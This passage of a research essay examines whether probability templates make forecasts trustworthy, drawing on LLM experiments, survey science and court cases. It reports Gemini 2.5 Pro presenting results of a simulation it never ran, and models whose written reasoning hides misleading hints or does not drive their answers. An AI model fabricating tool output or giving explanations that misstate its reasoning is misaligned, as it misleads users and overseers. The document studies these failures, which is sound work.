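Every model was much less accurate when its numbers disagreed, so a large gap between them is a useful warning. Some of that drop in accuracy is unavoidable, because two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. GPT-6.1 Sol had only two cases of disagreement and Claude Opus 5.5 had only four, so their figures in the last column are rough.

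All seven models had gaps near zero on simple problems whose prompts stated every probability. The largest gaps came from claims with several linked parts, where the prompt described the evidence only in words such as "most sources are careful". On these, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, which is about 16 and 20 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Both models had gaps of only about 0.1 on inspection logs that also described the evidence in words, so words alone weren't the main difficulty.

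Asking the question again helps with some of these gaps. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap. Gemini's tended to persist when Potash reworded the question, but GLM's mostly appeared with some wordings and not others, so averaging several answers would remove much of it.

A gap between the direct answer and the one implied by its parts doesn't show which is wrong. When Gemini's gap was large, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time. In such cases for Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer had a smaller average error (0.89 against 1.41 for Haiku, and 0.75 against 1.09 for DeepSeek). A program that always replaced the final entry with a recomputed one would therefore have helped Gemini and hurt the other two. If the planner's model writes 60% where its fields imply 73%, it is safest not to put much trust in either number yet.

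### When the correct posterior is known

Updating on evidence is a harder test than keeping a few probabilities consistent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares updates in models' token probabilities with the models' own likelihood ratios, and reports a stronger correlation in larger models. This doesn't show that the updates are the right size, because a correlation can be perfect even if every update is half as large as it should be.

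Filbry and colleagues also measured the size, using two games. In 20 Questions, the model has to identify an animal through yes-or-no questions, and rates how well each candidate fits all the answers so far. A program compares these ratings with the model's judgements about single questions. For example, if a model gives a 95% chance that the answer to "Does it swim?" is yes for an otter, and 5% for a cat, a yes should multiply the odds of otter over cat by 19.

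The other game, ProteinWorld, has an answer that doesn't depend on the model's judgments. A language model made up names for the proteins, their properties and the experiments that measure them, so that the answer couldn't be recalled from memory. The prompt gives the prior and the exact distribution of each property for each protein. The model being tested chooses an experiment, receives the result and writes a new probability for every protein.

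In one small example, Gemma 4 31B started with four equally likely proteins and a single measurement, which was 29 times as probable for a protein called Xylocorein as for the only serious alternative. The correct posterior for Xylocorein was 96.7%. Without extended reasoning, the model picked the right protein but gave it 64.3%, the posterior that a ratio of 1.8 would produce. With reasoning, it gave 96.7%.

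Filbry and colleagues tested five models without reasoning, and all of them moved far from the correct posterior within a few experiments. In both games, the probability they assigned to the true answer ended up at least 30 percentage points lower than when a Bayesian program did the updating and chose the experiments.

Reasoning removed most of this loss for the three models that offered it. On the simpler version of ProteinWorld, their posteriors were close to exact, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program. In 20 Questions, its updates were mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic slips or cases where the model ran out of tokens before finishing. Models also tended to use thousands of tokens rechecking a posterior that was already right.

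### A simulation that never ran

In the harder version of ProteinWorld, the likelihood has no formula because of how the properties depend on one another. The usual solution is Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a probability by drawing many random samples. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint, but it could not run code. The table shows its answers after two experiments in one example.

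| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, with an instruction not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0.0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0.0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

With reasoning only, the model described drawing samples, then reported results from a simulation it had not run. The 84.7% is confabulated precision, and it is hard to spot because the description of the method is correct. A reader who didn't know the model lacked a code tool would probably accept the number.

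With the instruction not to simulate, the model no longer made things up, but it still made errors. It used rough averages and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance. Ruling them out is especially damaging in a template that updates step by step, because odds of zero stay at zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio.

With Python available, Gemini wrote a correct simulation with a million samples for each protein. Its posteriors were close to exact across the experiment, and it matched the Bayesian program at finding the right protein. Filbry and colleagues tested code on only one model, from 2025. Not all models invent tool output when they can't run code. Gemma 4 31B recognised that it couldn't and went straight to an approximation.

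Filbry and colleagues also ask whether models still need outside software to manage their beliefs. They compared BED-LLM, in which a program does the updating in 20 Questions, with a prompt that told a reasoning model to do everything internally. The prompt worked about as well, but the model returned only its next question, so its success doesn't show that it carried out the calculation. Software that does the multiplication also guarantees that the answer follows from the recorded numbers, a separate benefit from guessing the right animal.

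### Exact arithmetic with doubtful inputs

These results leave little doubt that a model with a code tool can do the arithmetic in a template like the bridge's. It can combine a given prior and given likelihoods correctly, and multiplying three ratios is far easier than what Gemini did in ProteinWorld.

But ProteinWorld's prompt supplies the distributions, which no one does for a bridge. If early decks are really only 1.5 times as common among punctual bridges as among late ones, the correct posterior is 50%. Code will correctly compute 73% from a ratio of 4 and 50% from a ratio of 1.5, but the calculation doesn't show which ratio is right.

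The 20 Questions results don't help with this either, because the likelihoods come from the model itself. A model that wrongly assigns almost no probability to otters being able to swim could update consistently and still rule out the otter.

Models may also fail to detect bad numbers in what they read. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested models on a source whose statistics were either valid or impossible. On a scale of how far a model favours a source, the difference was at most 0.03 for every model tested, with or without reasoning. The models did respond to how methodical the source sounded. A planner who pastes in a report with an impossible failure rate therefore can't count on the model to flag the number before using it.

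### Explanations written to fit

The fields may not have influenced the answer, even if the inputs are good and the arithmetic is correct. Most research on this problem concerns chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that text hinting at a particular answer could change what models chose, without the models ever mentioning the hint in their written reasoning.

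In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues edited models' reasoning, for example by adding mistakes, to see whether the answer changed. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that the results varied widely and that larger models tended to depend less on their written reasoning.

Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found an especially clear mismatch between how the model computed the answer and how it explained it. One pathway estimates the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes adding the columns and carrying the 1. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains this result, and the full study is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey,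 Gurnee and colleagues.

The sum is correct, so recomputing it would not reveal any problem with the explanation. The same is true of a template whose ratios multiply to the final odds.

Anthropic also gave Claude a hint about the answer to a maths problem that was hard for it. The model sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer. In other cases, it wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no sign that it had. That evidence is weaker because their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

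Reasoning models write much more before they answer, but they may still leave out what influenced them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. The models chose the wrong answer suggested by the hint in 10,506 responses. The hint's keywords appeared in both the reasoning and the final answer in 32.4% of these responses, in the reasoning alone in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The share with keywords in the reasoning alone ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

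These figures are approximate because some models would have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint, and keywords such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for other reasons. Still, a completed template is part of the final answer, where models mentioned the hint much less often. If a planner mentions that the mayor expects the bridge to open on time, the comment could raise the forecast without appearing as evidence.

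The order of the fields can also mislead. A reasoning model may consider all the evidence before it starts filling in the template, so it may already have reached a conclusion when it writes the number labelled "prior". *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports that models' beliefs change meaningfully as they reason. Estimating the prior in a separate call, as LEAP does, avoids this problem.

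### Changing a step

Recent experiments have changed a single reasoning step and predicted exactly how the answer should change. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave small Qwen3 models chains of two to six made-up facts to follow, each leading from one invented name to the next. They then replaced the model's internal activations at one written step with activations from a run in which that step had a different name.

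With the 4-billion-parameter model, the answer changed to the predicted name in 76.9% of cases. The same replacement at random positions did this 11.3% of the time, so the model was mostly using the steps it wrote. The 1.7-billion-parameter model used its steps less: its answer changed to the predicted name in 54.8% of cases overall and 29.7% on chains of six.

Editing the name in the text changed the larger model's answer in 88.2% of cases, 11.4 percentage points more often than the activation test did on matched items. A model may follow an edited step because it rereads the text, even if its original answer didn't depend on that step. Tests that edit a template's numbers could therefore overstate how much the answer depends on those numbers.

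Some evidence also suggests that models calculate numbers as they write them. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) examines short arithmetic problems with an intermediate value. In a check of 40 pairs, replacing the model's internal state from the twelfth layer on, at points before the written reasoning, never changed the value it later wrote. The model seems to have worked out the value while writing rather than copying one it had already computed.

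Other tasks give the opposite result. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaces the reasoning with "..." or plants a mistake that implies the opposite answer, and concludes that models often decide first and justify it afterwards. One likely reason for the difference is that a model depends on a written step mainly when it can't easily get the answer without it.

### Changing an entry on a form

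In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to altering the bridge template. They tested 12 open-weight models on tasks where the entries on a form fully determine the answer. In one, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking a checklist, and the grade is the number of items marked true. In another, it lists the value of each variable in a short program, then predicts what the program will return.

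For example, a function adds 1 to its input and returns twice the result. If the input is 3, the model records y = 4 and answers 8. The researchers change the entry to y = 7 and have the model write the final answer again. If the model uses the entry, it should now write 14.

The table shows how often the final answer matched the entries for four of the models, before and after the researchers changed something.

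| Model | Grade matches own checklist | Grade matches edited checklist | Output matches own variable values | Output matches edited values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 92% | 74% | 48% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85% | 86% | 66% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 77% | 60% | 47% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83% | 83% | 74% | 17% |

The larger models followed an edited checklist about as often as their own. But on the programming task, Qwen3 235B's answers matched its own entries the most of all 12 models and edited entries the least. It could read the function and calculate the output directly, so it had little need for the values in the checklist.

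Forecasting is probably more like the programming task. A model can read that the deck is finished and the load test is booked, and write a probability without using the ratios in between. But Somov and colleagues turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode, and the other models date from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

Telling a model to obey the form had mixed effects. One prompt called the entries "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". With this prompt, Qwen3 8B's share of cases that matched both before and after an edit rose from 52% to 63% on grading but fell from 31% to 21% on a fact-checking task.

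Results were far better when the model passed its entries to a program that calculated the answer. Among eight models, the share of answers that matched the original entries but not the edited ones fell below 3 percentage points in most cases. Somov and colleagues infer that much of the original problem was difficulty with the calculation. But the models now only had to copy their entries, so a model that would otherwise have ignored its entries could also pass. Either way, the program is a practical solution for a planner who wants to correct a ratio and see the forecast change.

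People can miss mismatches too. Somov and colleagues present an example in which Qwen3 8B marks four checklist items true but gives a grade of 6, and they describe the checklist as supporting that grade. A line of code that counted the items would have caught the error.

### Can a field help if the model ignores its value?

A defender of templates could reply that a template can be useful even if the value doesn't determine the answer. Asking for a base rate may bring similar bridges into a model's reasoning, which could improve the forecast even if the model then doesn't use the 10% it wrote.

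Somov and colleagues' results give this reply some support. On a task that involved checking claims against tables, having the model write a formal query first raised average accuracy from 41% to 49%. Yet the answer matched the query both before and after an edit in only about 22% of cases. The query seems to have helped without determining the answer, perhaps by directing the model to the right rows and columns.

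If a numeric field helps only by directing the model's attention, a text field about similar bridges should work just as well, and it wouldn't leave a figure like 10% for someone to quote later. The forecasting experiments with base-rate prompts don't show whether numeric fields help only in this way, because none of them changed the base rate after the model had written it.

An experiment could separate the two effects by giving the same resolved questions to several versions of a template:

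| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| No base-rate field against a text field about similar cases | Directing attention to similar cases affects accuracy |
| The text field against a field for a number | Writing a number has a further effect |
| The model's own number against one that a program has changed | The final answer depends on the value |

In the last comparison, if the program changes the bridge's prior from 10% to 20% and leaves the ratios alone, the final probability should rise from 73% to 86%. If it stays at 73% and the text field works as well as the numeric one, the number itself has no useful effect.

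The changed numbers would have to be plausible, since a model may be right to ignore a prior of 99% for a city bridge. The experiment should also place the same changed number somewhere irrelevant on the form, much as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced activations at random positions. If the forecast moves just as far, the model is reacting to a nearby number and not using it as a prior.

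## What happens when people must put numbers on a form?

Survey researchers have spent decades testing how changes to a form affect people's answers. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether Congress should repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which doesn't exist. About a third gave an opinion, according to *Other Problems with Polls*. When the researchers offered "no opinion" as an answer, at most about 10% still gave an opinion.

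Researchers call such answers pseudo-opinions. Their frequency depends a great deal on the question and the setting. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, cite earlier studies with rates from 10% to about 70%. When the polling firm YouGov repeated the Public Affairs Act question in Britain, 18% of people had a view, as Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*

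In their own online experiment in 2019, Andersen and colleagues asked 1,288 people in Germany whether their opinion of 14 organisations was mostly positive or mostly negative. Eight of the organisations were real, such as Greenpeace, and the researchers had invented the other six. A random half of the people saw a "don't know" option. The others could skip a question by clicking "continue", but nobody told them so. The table gives the share who expressed an opinion.

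| Invented organisation | No "don't know" option | With "don't know" option |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 86% | 63% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 78% | 41% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 66% | 24% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 65% | 22% |
| World Space Agency | 59% | 21% |
| Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation | 40% | 7% |

The option to decline lowered the average rate from about 66% to 30%. Everyone was free not to answer, so most of this effect must come from telling people that they could decline. Telling GPT-5 the same thing had a similar effect when it looked for evidence of bicameralism.

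### Where pseudo-opinions come from

One theory is that people pick an answer at random to get past the question. Another is that they work out what the question probably means and answer that. *Fictitious issues revisited* supports the second theory. It found that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give pseudo-opinions, while people who knew more about politics were less likely to.

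The German results also suggest that people were using the names. An "Environmental Court" presumably protects the environment, and most people who gave an opinion of it were positive. The name "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation" gives no hint of its work, and it drew the fewest opinions. But people took only about three seconds per invented organisation on average, and faster answers were slightly more likely to be pseudo-opinions. Andersen and colleagues conclude that people mostly made a quick guess from whatever the name suggested.

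Such a guess can contain some information, since someone who approves of an "Environmental Court" probably cares about the environment. But the form records the guess the same way it records an informed opinion, as with GPT-5.5's "frustrated" customer.

### When 50% means "no idea"

People can also use a number to express ignorance. When surveys ask for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, a surprising number of people often answer exactly 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found in two studies that this cluster appeared when people could write any number and disappeared when they chose from a scale with marked options. Apparently, some people wrote 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense of having no idea.

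Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, likewise describe people who write "50" to mean the phrase "fifty-fifty" without intending the number. Taking these answers literally can badly distort an average. Suppose 80 people put the chance of some illness at 10%, and another 20 write 50% because they don't know. The average is 18%, nearly double the figure given by the people who had an actual estimate. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, propose a correction that redistributes the excess 50s over the rest of the scale. It can improve the overall distribution, but it can't recover what any one person meant.

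Murphy's forecasting agent used 0.50 in the same way at the start of the WorldAtlas question, but "No information" appeared beside the number.

### Six frequencies without evidence

A made-up survey answer is usually one among hundreds, but made-up inputs to a calculation can combine into a single impressive result. A famous example is *People v. Collins* (1968), in which California's highest court reviewed the robbery trial of Malcolm and Janet Collins.

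Witnesses had described a blonde woman running from the scene and a bearded Black man driving her away in a yellow car. The victim couldn't identify Janet Collins, and there was some doubt about a witness's identification of Malcolm. To strengthen the case, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor and asked whether he could give the probability that a car would be yellow. The instructor said that he couldn't. The prosecutor then proposed a number for this and for five other characteristics:

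| Characteristic | Assumed frequency |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blonde hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying these gives 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor called the estimates conservative and suggested that the true figure was more like one in a billion. The jury convicted the couple, and Malcolm Collins appealed.

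The court reversed his conviction. It found no evidence for any of the six frequencies, and no proof that the characteristics were independent, which the multiplication requires. Most men with beards also have moustaches, for example. If all of them do, the moustache adds nothing and the result becomes 1 in 3 million. Errors in the individual numbers also multiply. If all six frequencies were half what they should be, the correct result would be 64 times larger, or 1 in 187,500.

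Even if accurate, 1 in 12 million would be the probability that a randomly chosen couple matched the description. The prosecutor in effect used it as the posterior probability that the Collinses were innocent. If the guilty couple certainly matched the description, the match would have a likelihood ratio of 12 million, but calculating a posterior also requires a prior. Suppose any of 12 million couples could have committed the robbery, and nothing else pointed to the Collinses. Their prior odds of guilt would be about 1 to 12 million, and the match would raise these to even odds, a 50% chance of guilt.

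In an appendix, the court calculated the chance that a second couple matched the description, given that at least one did. With 12 million couples, the expected number of matches is one. The chances of no match and of exactly one match are then each 36.8%, and the chance of two or more is 26.4%. The witnesses saw a matching couple, which rules out zero matches, so the chance of a second couple is 26.4/63.2, or about 42%.

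But the court didn't have good evidence for the 12 million couples either. It wrote that the true number was impossible to determine, though it must be more than several million. With 5 million couples, the same calculation gives about 19%, and with 1 million it gives 4%. The appendix is still a sound criticism of the prosecutor's reasoning, because it shows how much depends on a number he left out, but it is weaker as an estimate of how many such couples there were.

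### A likelihood ratio for a pair of shoes

The English murder case R v T is harder to judge, because the expert had data for some of the inputs. An examiner from the Forensic Science Service compared marks at the crime scene with a pair of Nike trainers from the defendant's house. For each feature, the examiner estimated how often another shoe would match. *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It* (2012) gives the details:

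| Feature | Share of other shoes that would match | Likelihood ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole pattern | 20% | 5 | Shoes that the service had examined |
| Size | 10% | 10 | 3% in sales data, raised by judgement |
| Wear | 50% | 2 | The examiner's estimate |
| Damage | 100% | 1 | The examiner's estimate |

The ratios multiply to 100. The service's table for turning ratios into words described 10 to 100 as "moderate support". The examiner reported moderate scientific support for the view that these shoes had made the marks, and did not mention the ratios or the table to the jury.

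The result depended heavily on the examiner's judgement. The examiner used a higher figure for size than the 3% in the data because wear and unclear marks make a shoe's exact size uncertain. That seems reasonable, but using 3% would have raised the total to 333, enough for a stronger label.

The choice of data mattered even more. Under cross-examination, the examiner said that Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with this sole over ten years, and that British shops had sold about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. Taken at face value, those figures raise the pattern's ratio from 5 to about 380, and the total to about 7,600. The service's own records were more favourable to the defendant, and Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues argue in *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (2011) that they may well have been the better source, since people suspected of crimes don't buy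 the same shoes as the general public.

In 2010, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial. It objected that the examiner had kept the calculation out of the report, and that the data were too poor to support the calculation. The service's records covered 8,122 shoes, while people in Britain bought about 42 million a year. The judges accepted likelihood ratios for DNA, where the statistics are much firmer, but not for footwear. They preferred an examiner to testify that a shoe "could have made" a mark, or to give a stronger opinion based on experience.

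### How forensic statisticians replied

Redmayne and colleagues agree that the examiner should have disclosed the calculation. But they find "could have made" a poor substitute, since it is true of every matching shoe and jurors may take it to mean "probably made". They also defend breaking the evidence into parts, because another expert can then check each part, as happened in this case. They add that numbers help examiners use phrases like "moderate support" consistently.

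They also reject the comparison between 8,122 shoes and 42 million. An opinion poll can work with about 1,000 voters from an electorate of tens of millions if the sample is suitable. They think the judges should have asked whether the data were good enough for a restrained conclusion of "moderate support", although an exact figure would have needed better data.

*If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part II)* (2012) also objects that if an examiner lacks the data and experience to estimate a likelihood ratio, it is hard to see how the same examiner could have a useful opinion about whether the shoes made the marks. Removing the numbers only hides this weakness. *The likelihood-ratio framework and forensic evidence in court* argues that the framework is a matter of logic, so it doesn't depend on having a database.

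These replies make a good case for the method but a weaker one for the particular number. Logic requires the examiner to ask how common such wear is among other shoes, but it can't supply the answer of 50%. *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012) says that a later appeal ruling, R v South, let examiners give the verbal equivalent of a ratio when its precise value is uncertain. This avoids an overly exact figure, but jurors who hear only the phrase can't tell which inputs came from records and which from judgement.

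The examiner also described the calculation as a way to confirm an opinion that came mostly from experience. If so, that is not improper, but the four ratios may not have produced the conclusion, as may also happen when a model completes a template. An examiner who already expected "moderate support" could have chosen 10% for the size without noticing that the expectation influenced the choice.

### Forms that are too coarse

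Replacing numbers with broad categories has its own problems. Many organisations have staff rate a hazard's likelihood and severity on short scales, then look up its priority in a grid called a risk matrix. Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

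A simple matrix might count a likelihood above 50% and a loss above $500,000 as high. It rates a hazard "medium" if one of the two is high and "low" if neither is.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded basement | 40% | $350,000 | $140,000 | Low |
| Broken lift | 60% | $150,000 | $90,000 | Medium |

The matrix puts the lift first, although the flood has the larger expected loss. Cox found that when likely hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, a matrix can do worse than ranking hazards at random. This is a mathematical result, so it doesn't show how often real lists of hazards fit this pattern. Many probably do, since few organisations tolerate hazards that are both frequent and disastrous.

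Here the staff may know more than the form lets them record, as can also happen with LEAP's verbal labels.

### Intervals that are too narrow

People are also overconfident when a form asks for a range. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked people questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. People gave a low and a high estimate so that they were, say, 80% sure the answer lay between them. The intervals contained the answer much less often than that, and in some cases they were only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

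The wording made a considerable difference. People did better when they were asked for each end of the range separately, such as a year they were 90% sure came before the flight and then one they were 90% sure came after it. They did better still when they also gave a middle estimate. One explanation is that each question makes people think again about what they know, whereas someone who gives a range all at once may start from a best guess and add a little on each side. People were also much less overconfident when they chose between two answers and said how sure they were.

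Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge took this further in 2010, in *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment*. Their form lists every possible range of values, and people give each range a probability. A program then works out the interval. For the cost of a bridge, a planner might write:

| Cost | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under $40 million | 5% |
| $40 million to $50 million | 20% |
| $50 million to $60 million | 35% |
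| $60 million to $70 million | 20% |
| $70 million to $80 million | 12% |
| Over $80 million | 8% |

The three most likely ranges add up to 75%, and adding the next one brings the total to 87%, so the planner's 80% interval is $40 million to $80 million. If the planner had written only a low and a high figure, they might never have considered a cost above $70 million.

In three experiments, this method significantly reduced overconfidence compared with asking for an interval directly. The list could hint at where the answer lies, but the benefit held up when the researchers changed the list's range and how finely they divided it. People who had used the method later gave better intervals in the ordinary format too. The researchers infer that people normally ignore outcomes outside their interval, rather than considering them and judging them too unlikely.

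The FermiEval intervals built from token probabilities also came from adding up the probabilities of separate answers. None of the formats that Renda and colleagues compared makes a model consider every range in turn, so their finding that format mattered little may not apply to a format that does.

### What rounding costs a good forecaster

The best evidence for precise numbers comes from the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 of the volunteers' forecasts to test whether the exact numbers mattered. They rounded each forecast to a category, such as one of the seven verbal categories that US intelligence agencies recommend, and calculated how much less accurate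 the rounded forecasts were.

Rounding made the forecasts consistently less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The result did not depend on extreme forecasts or on questions that were about to resolve.

To see why rounding can hurt, suppose an event has a true probability p and a forecaster states q. The expected Brier score is:

expected score = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is unavoidable, and rounding affects only the second. US intelligence guidance defines "unlikely" as 20% to 45%, with a midpoint of 32.5%. If one event has a 22% chance and another has a 43% chance, replacing both probabilities with the midpoint moves each by 10.5 percentage points and worsens each forecast's expected score by 0.011. The base-rate prompt improved models' forecasts by about the same amount in the experiments by Schoenegger and colleagues.

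But if the forecaster has no idea where an event lies within the category, the difference between 22% and 43% is noise, and moving both to a sensible middle value will improve the score on average. So the loss from rounding is evidence that the forecasters' finer distinctions contained information. A subjective forecast, with no formula or database behind it, can still justify more precision than a word like "unlikely" allows.

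The rounding test measures how much precision a group of forecasters can support on a certain kind of question. Weaker forecasters lost less accuracy when their numbers were rounded, so the test doesn't justify the same precision for everyone.

Numbers also help the people who have to act on a forecast. In October 2005, researchers asked experts for the probability that H5N1 bird flu would start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* reports that most public health experts put it at around 10% and a minority were much more worried, while technology experts gave higher figures. The technology experts had probably noticed the public health experts' concern and assumed the probability was high. But a 10% chance was reason enough for concern, given an expected death rate of 15% among those infected. Hearing the public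 health experts' number would have prevented that misunderstanding, even if nobody could say whether 8% or 12% was more accurate.

### A template for intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies have long used a structured template called the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), devised by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks in each cell whether the evidence is consistent with the hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks highest. ACH is meant to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite explanation.

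David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) in a 2018 article, *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*. Analysts used statistics about four invented tribes to judge which one a person belonged to, so their answers could be compared with the correct probabilities. One group had recently trained in ACH and used it. The other group had no ACH training and could use any method.

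The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the other group's probabilities were more coherent and slightly more accurate. The template seems to have improved an intermediate step without improving the answer. Similarly, some models completed their entries correctly and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

For their 2019 article, *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel randomly assigned fifty analysts to use ACH or not, and studied their written notes. The trained analysts did not follow all of the method's steps. The evidence that ACH reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements more inconsistent. A supporter of ACH could object that this wasn't a fair test of the full method, but the method's value to an agency depends on how its analysts actually use it.

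The bridge example suggests one reason ACH might not help. An early deck is consistent with a bridge that finishes on time and with one that finishes late, since one late bridge in five has an early deck. An analyst could mark the early deck as consistent with both and treat it as useless, even though it has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of finishing on time.

Mandel and colleagues did find a way to improve the analysts' answers. Many analysts gave the four tribes probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. A program replaced each set with the closest one that did, so that 40%, 30%, 30% and 20% would become 35%, 25%, 25% and 15%. It then combined the answers of several analysts. Together, the two steps reduced the average error by 61% without a more elaborate form.

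### What the successful forecasters had

The volunteers in the tournament worked under conditions that survey respondents and expert witnesses rarely have. They received Brier scores, saw how questions turned out, and made forecasts over months or years. They could revise a forecast when news arrived and skip questions they knew nothing about. The organisers also gave a randomly chosen group of them a short training course in probability, which improved their accuracy.

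Letting people decline to answer has the clearest experimental support in the survey research, because Andersen and colleagues varied only that. But it won't always be enough. In their experiment, 63% of people still gave an opinion of the Environmental Court when "don't know" was on the screen. In the Collins trial, the mathematics instructor declined to provide numbers, so the prosecutor supplied them instead.

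The effects of feedback, scoring and practice are harder to separate, because the tournament's volunteers had all three and were also unusually interested in forecasting. The questions matter too. Practice cannot make someone's opinion of the Public Affairs Act correct, because there is nothing to know about it. Feedback helps only when the person has some relevant information and needs to learn how much to rely on it.

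Forensic experts could get more feedback than they usually do. Morrison (2022), in *A response to Busey & Klutzke (2022)*, argues that likelihood ratios need calibration whether they come from a statistical model or from an expert's judgement. A footwear examiner could assign likelihood ratios to many pairs of marks and shoes when someone else knows whether each shoe made the mark. If a ratio of 100 is only 20 times as common among true matches as among false ones, the ratio reported in court should be 20. The examiner's 50% for wear could remain a personal estimate, but the final ratio would be based on test results.

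### How far does the comparison with models go?

Tiredness and boredom are more likely than embarrassment to explain why people give pseudo-opinions. The German survey had no interviewer, yet rates of pseudo-opinions still reached 86%, and the people who answered fastest gave the most. A model doesn't get tired or bored, so if it behaves similarly, it must be for some other reason.

A model's training is one possible explanation. Models learn from human text, which presumably includes far more completed forms than forms with an honest "I don't know". Together with the format training that Usman suspects, this could produce the same behaviour without the human motive, but none of the experiments on forms tested this explanation.

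People and GPT-5.5 both invented many fewer answers when the form let them decline. GPT-5.5 was far more sensitive to this option than the people in Germany, while most of the open-weight models in Usman's experiment hardly responded to it. Differences between models are therefore much larger than the difference between people and GPT-5.5, and a designer can't use the survey results to predict how often a particular model will decline.

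People and models also seem to default to different numbers. Someone with no idea may write 50%, whereas models rating their own answers mostly give numbers near the top of the scale, such as GPT-5.2's 95. Part of this difference comes from the question, since people would probably also give high numbers if asked to rate answers they had just chosen. Still, a correction developed for human 50s would miss most of a model's unsupported numbers.

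Combining answers works less well for models than for human analysts. Analysts know different things and make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. Zou and Liu found that repeated answers from one model tend to share their errors, so combining answers from several different models should work better.

A tournament forecaster learns from the feedback each result provides, but a model that completes a template today won't have learned from yesterday's outcome unless someone gives it a record or retrains it. But developers can score a model on thousands of resolved questions in the time it takes a person to answer a few, and can rescale its numbers with a program. Models can therefore have the conditions that helped the volunteers if developers supply them.

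Some of the human evidence is about the form's reader, so it applies whether a person or a model fills in the form. The court in the Collins case believed that few jurors could resist giving too much weight to a numerical index of guilt. That was the judges' opinion, not an experimental finding, but a figure of 1 in 12 million would look just as authoritative in a model's report. In court, the defence can at least question the person who produced the figure. A planner can ask a model where its number came from, but the model may make up an explanation afterwards.

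Friedman and colleagues' rounding test would be easy to run on models. A developer could round a few thousand resolved forecasts to the nearest 10% and compare the Brier scores before and after. Rounding reduced accuracy in the tournament, but it might not do so for a model, especially one that already uses only a couple of dozen different numbers. If the rounded forecasts score just as well, the template could ask for steps of ten percentage points without losing accuracy.
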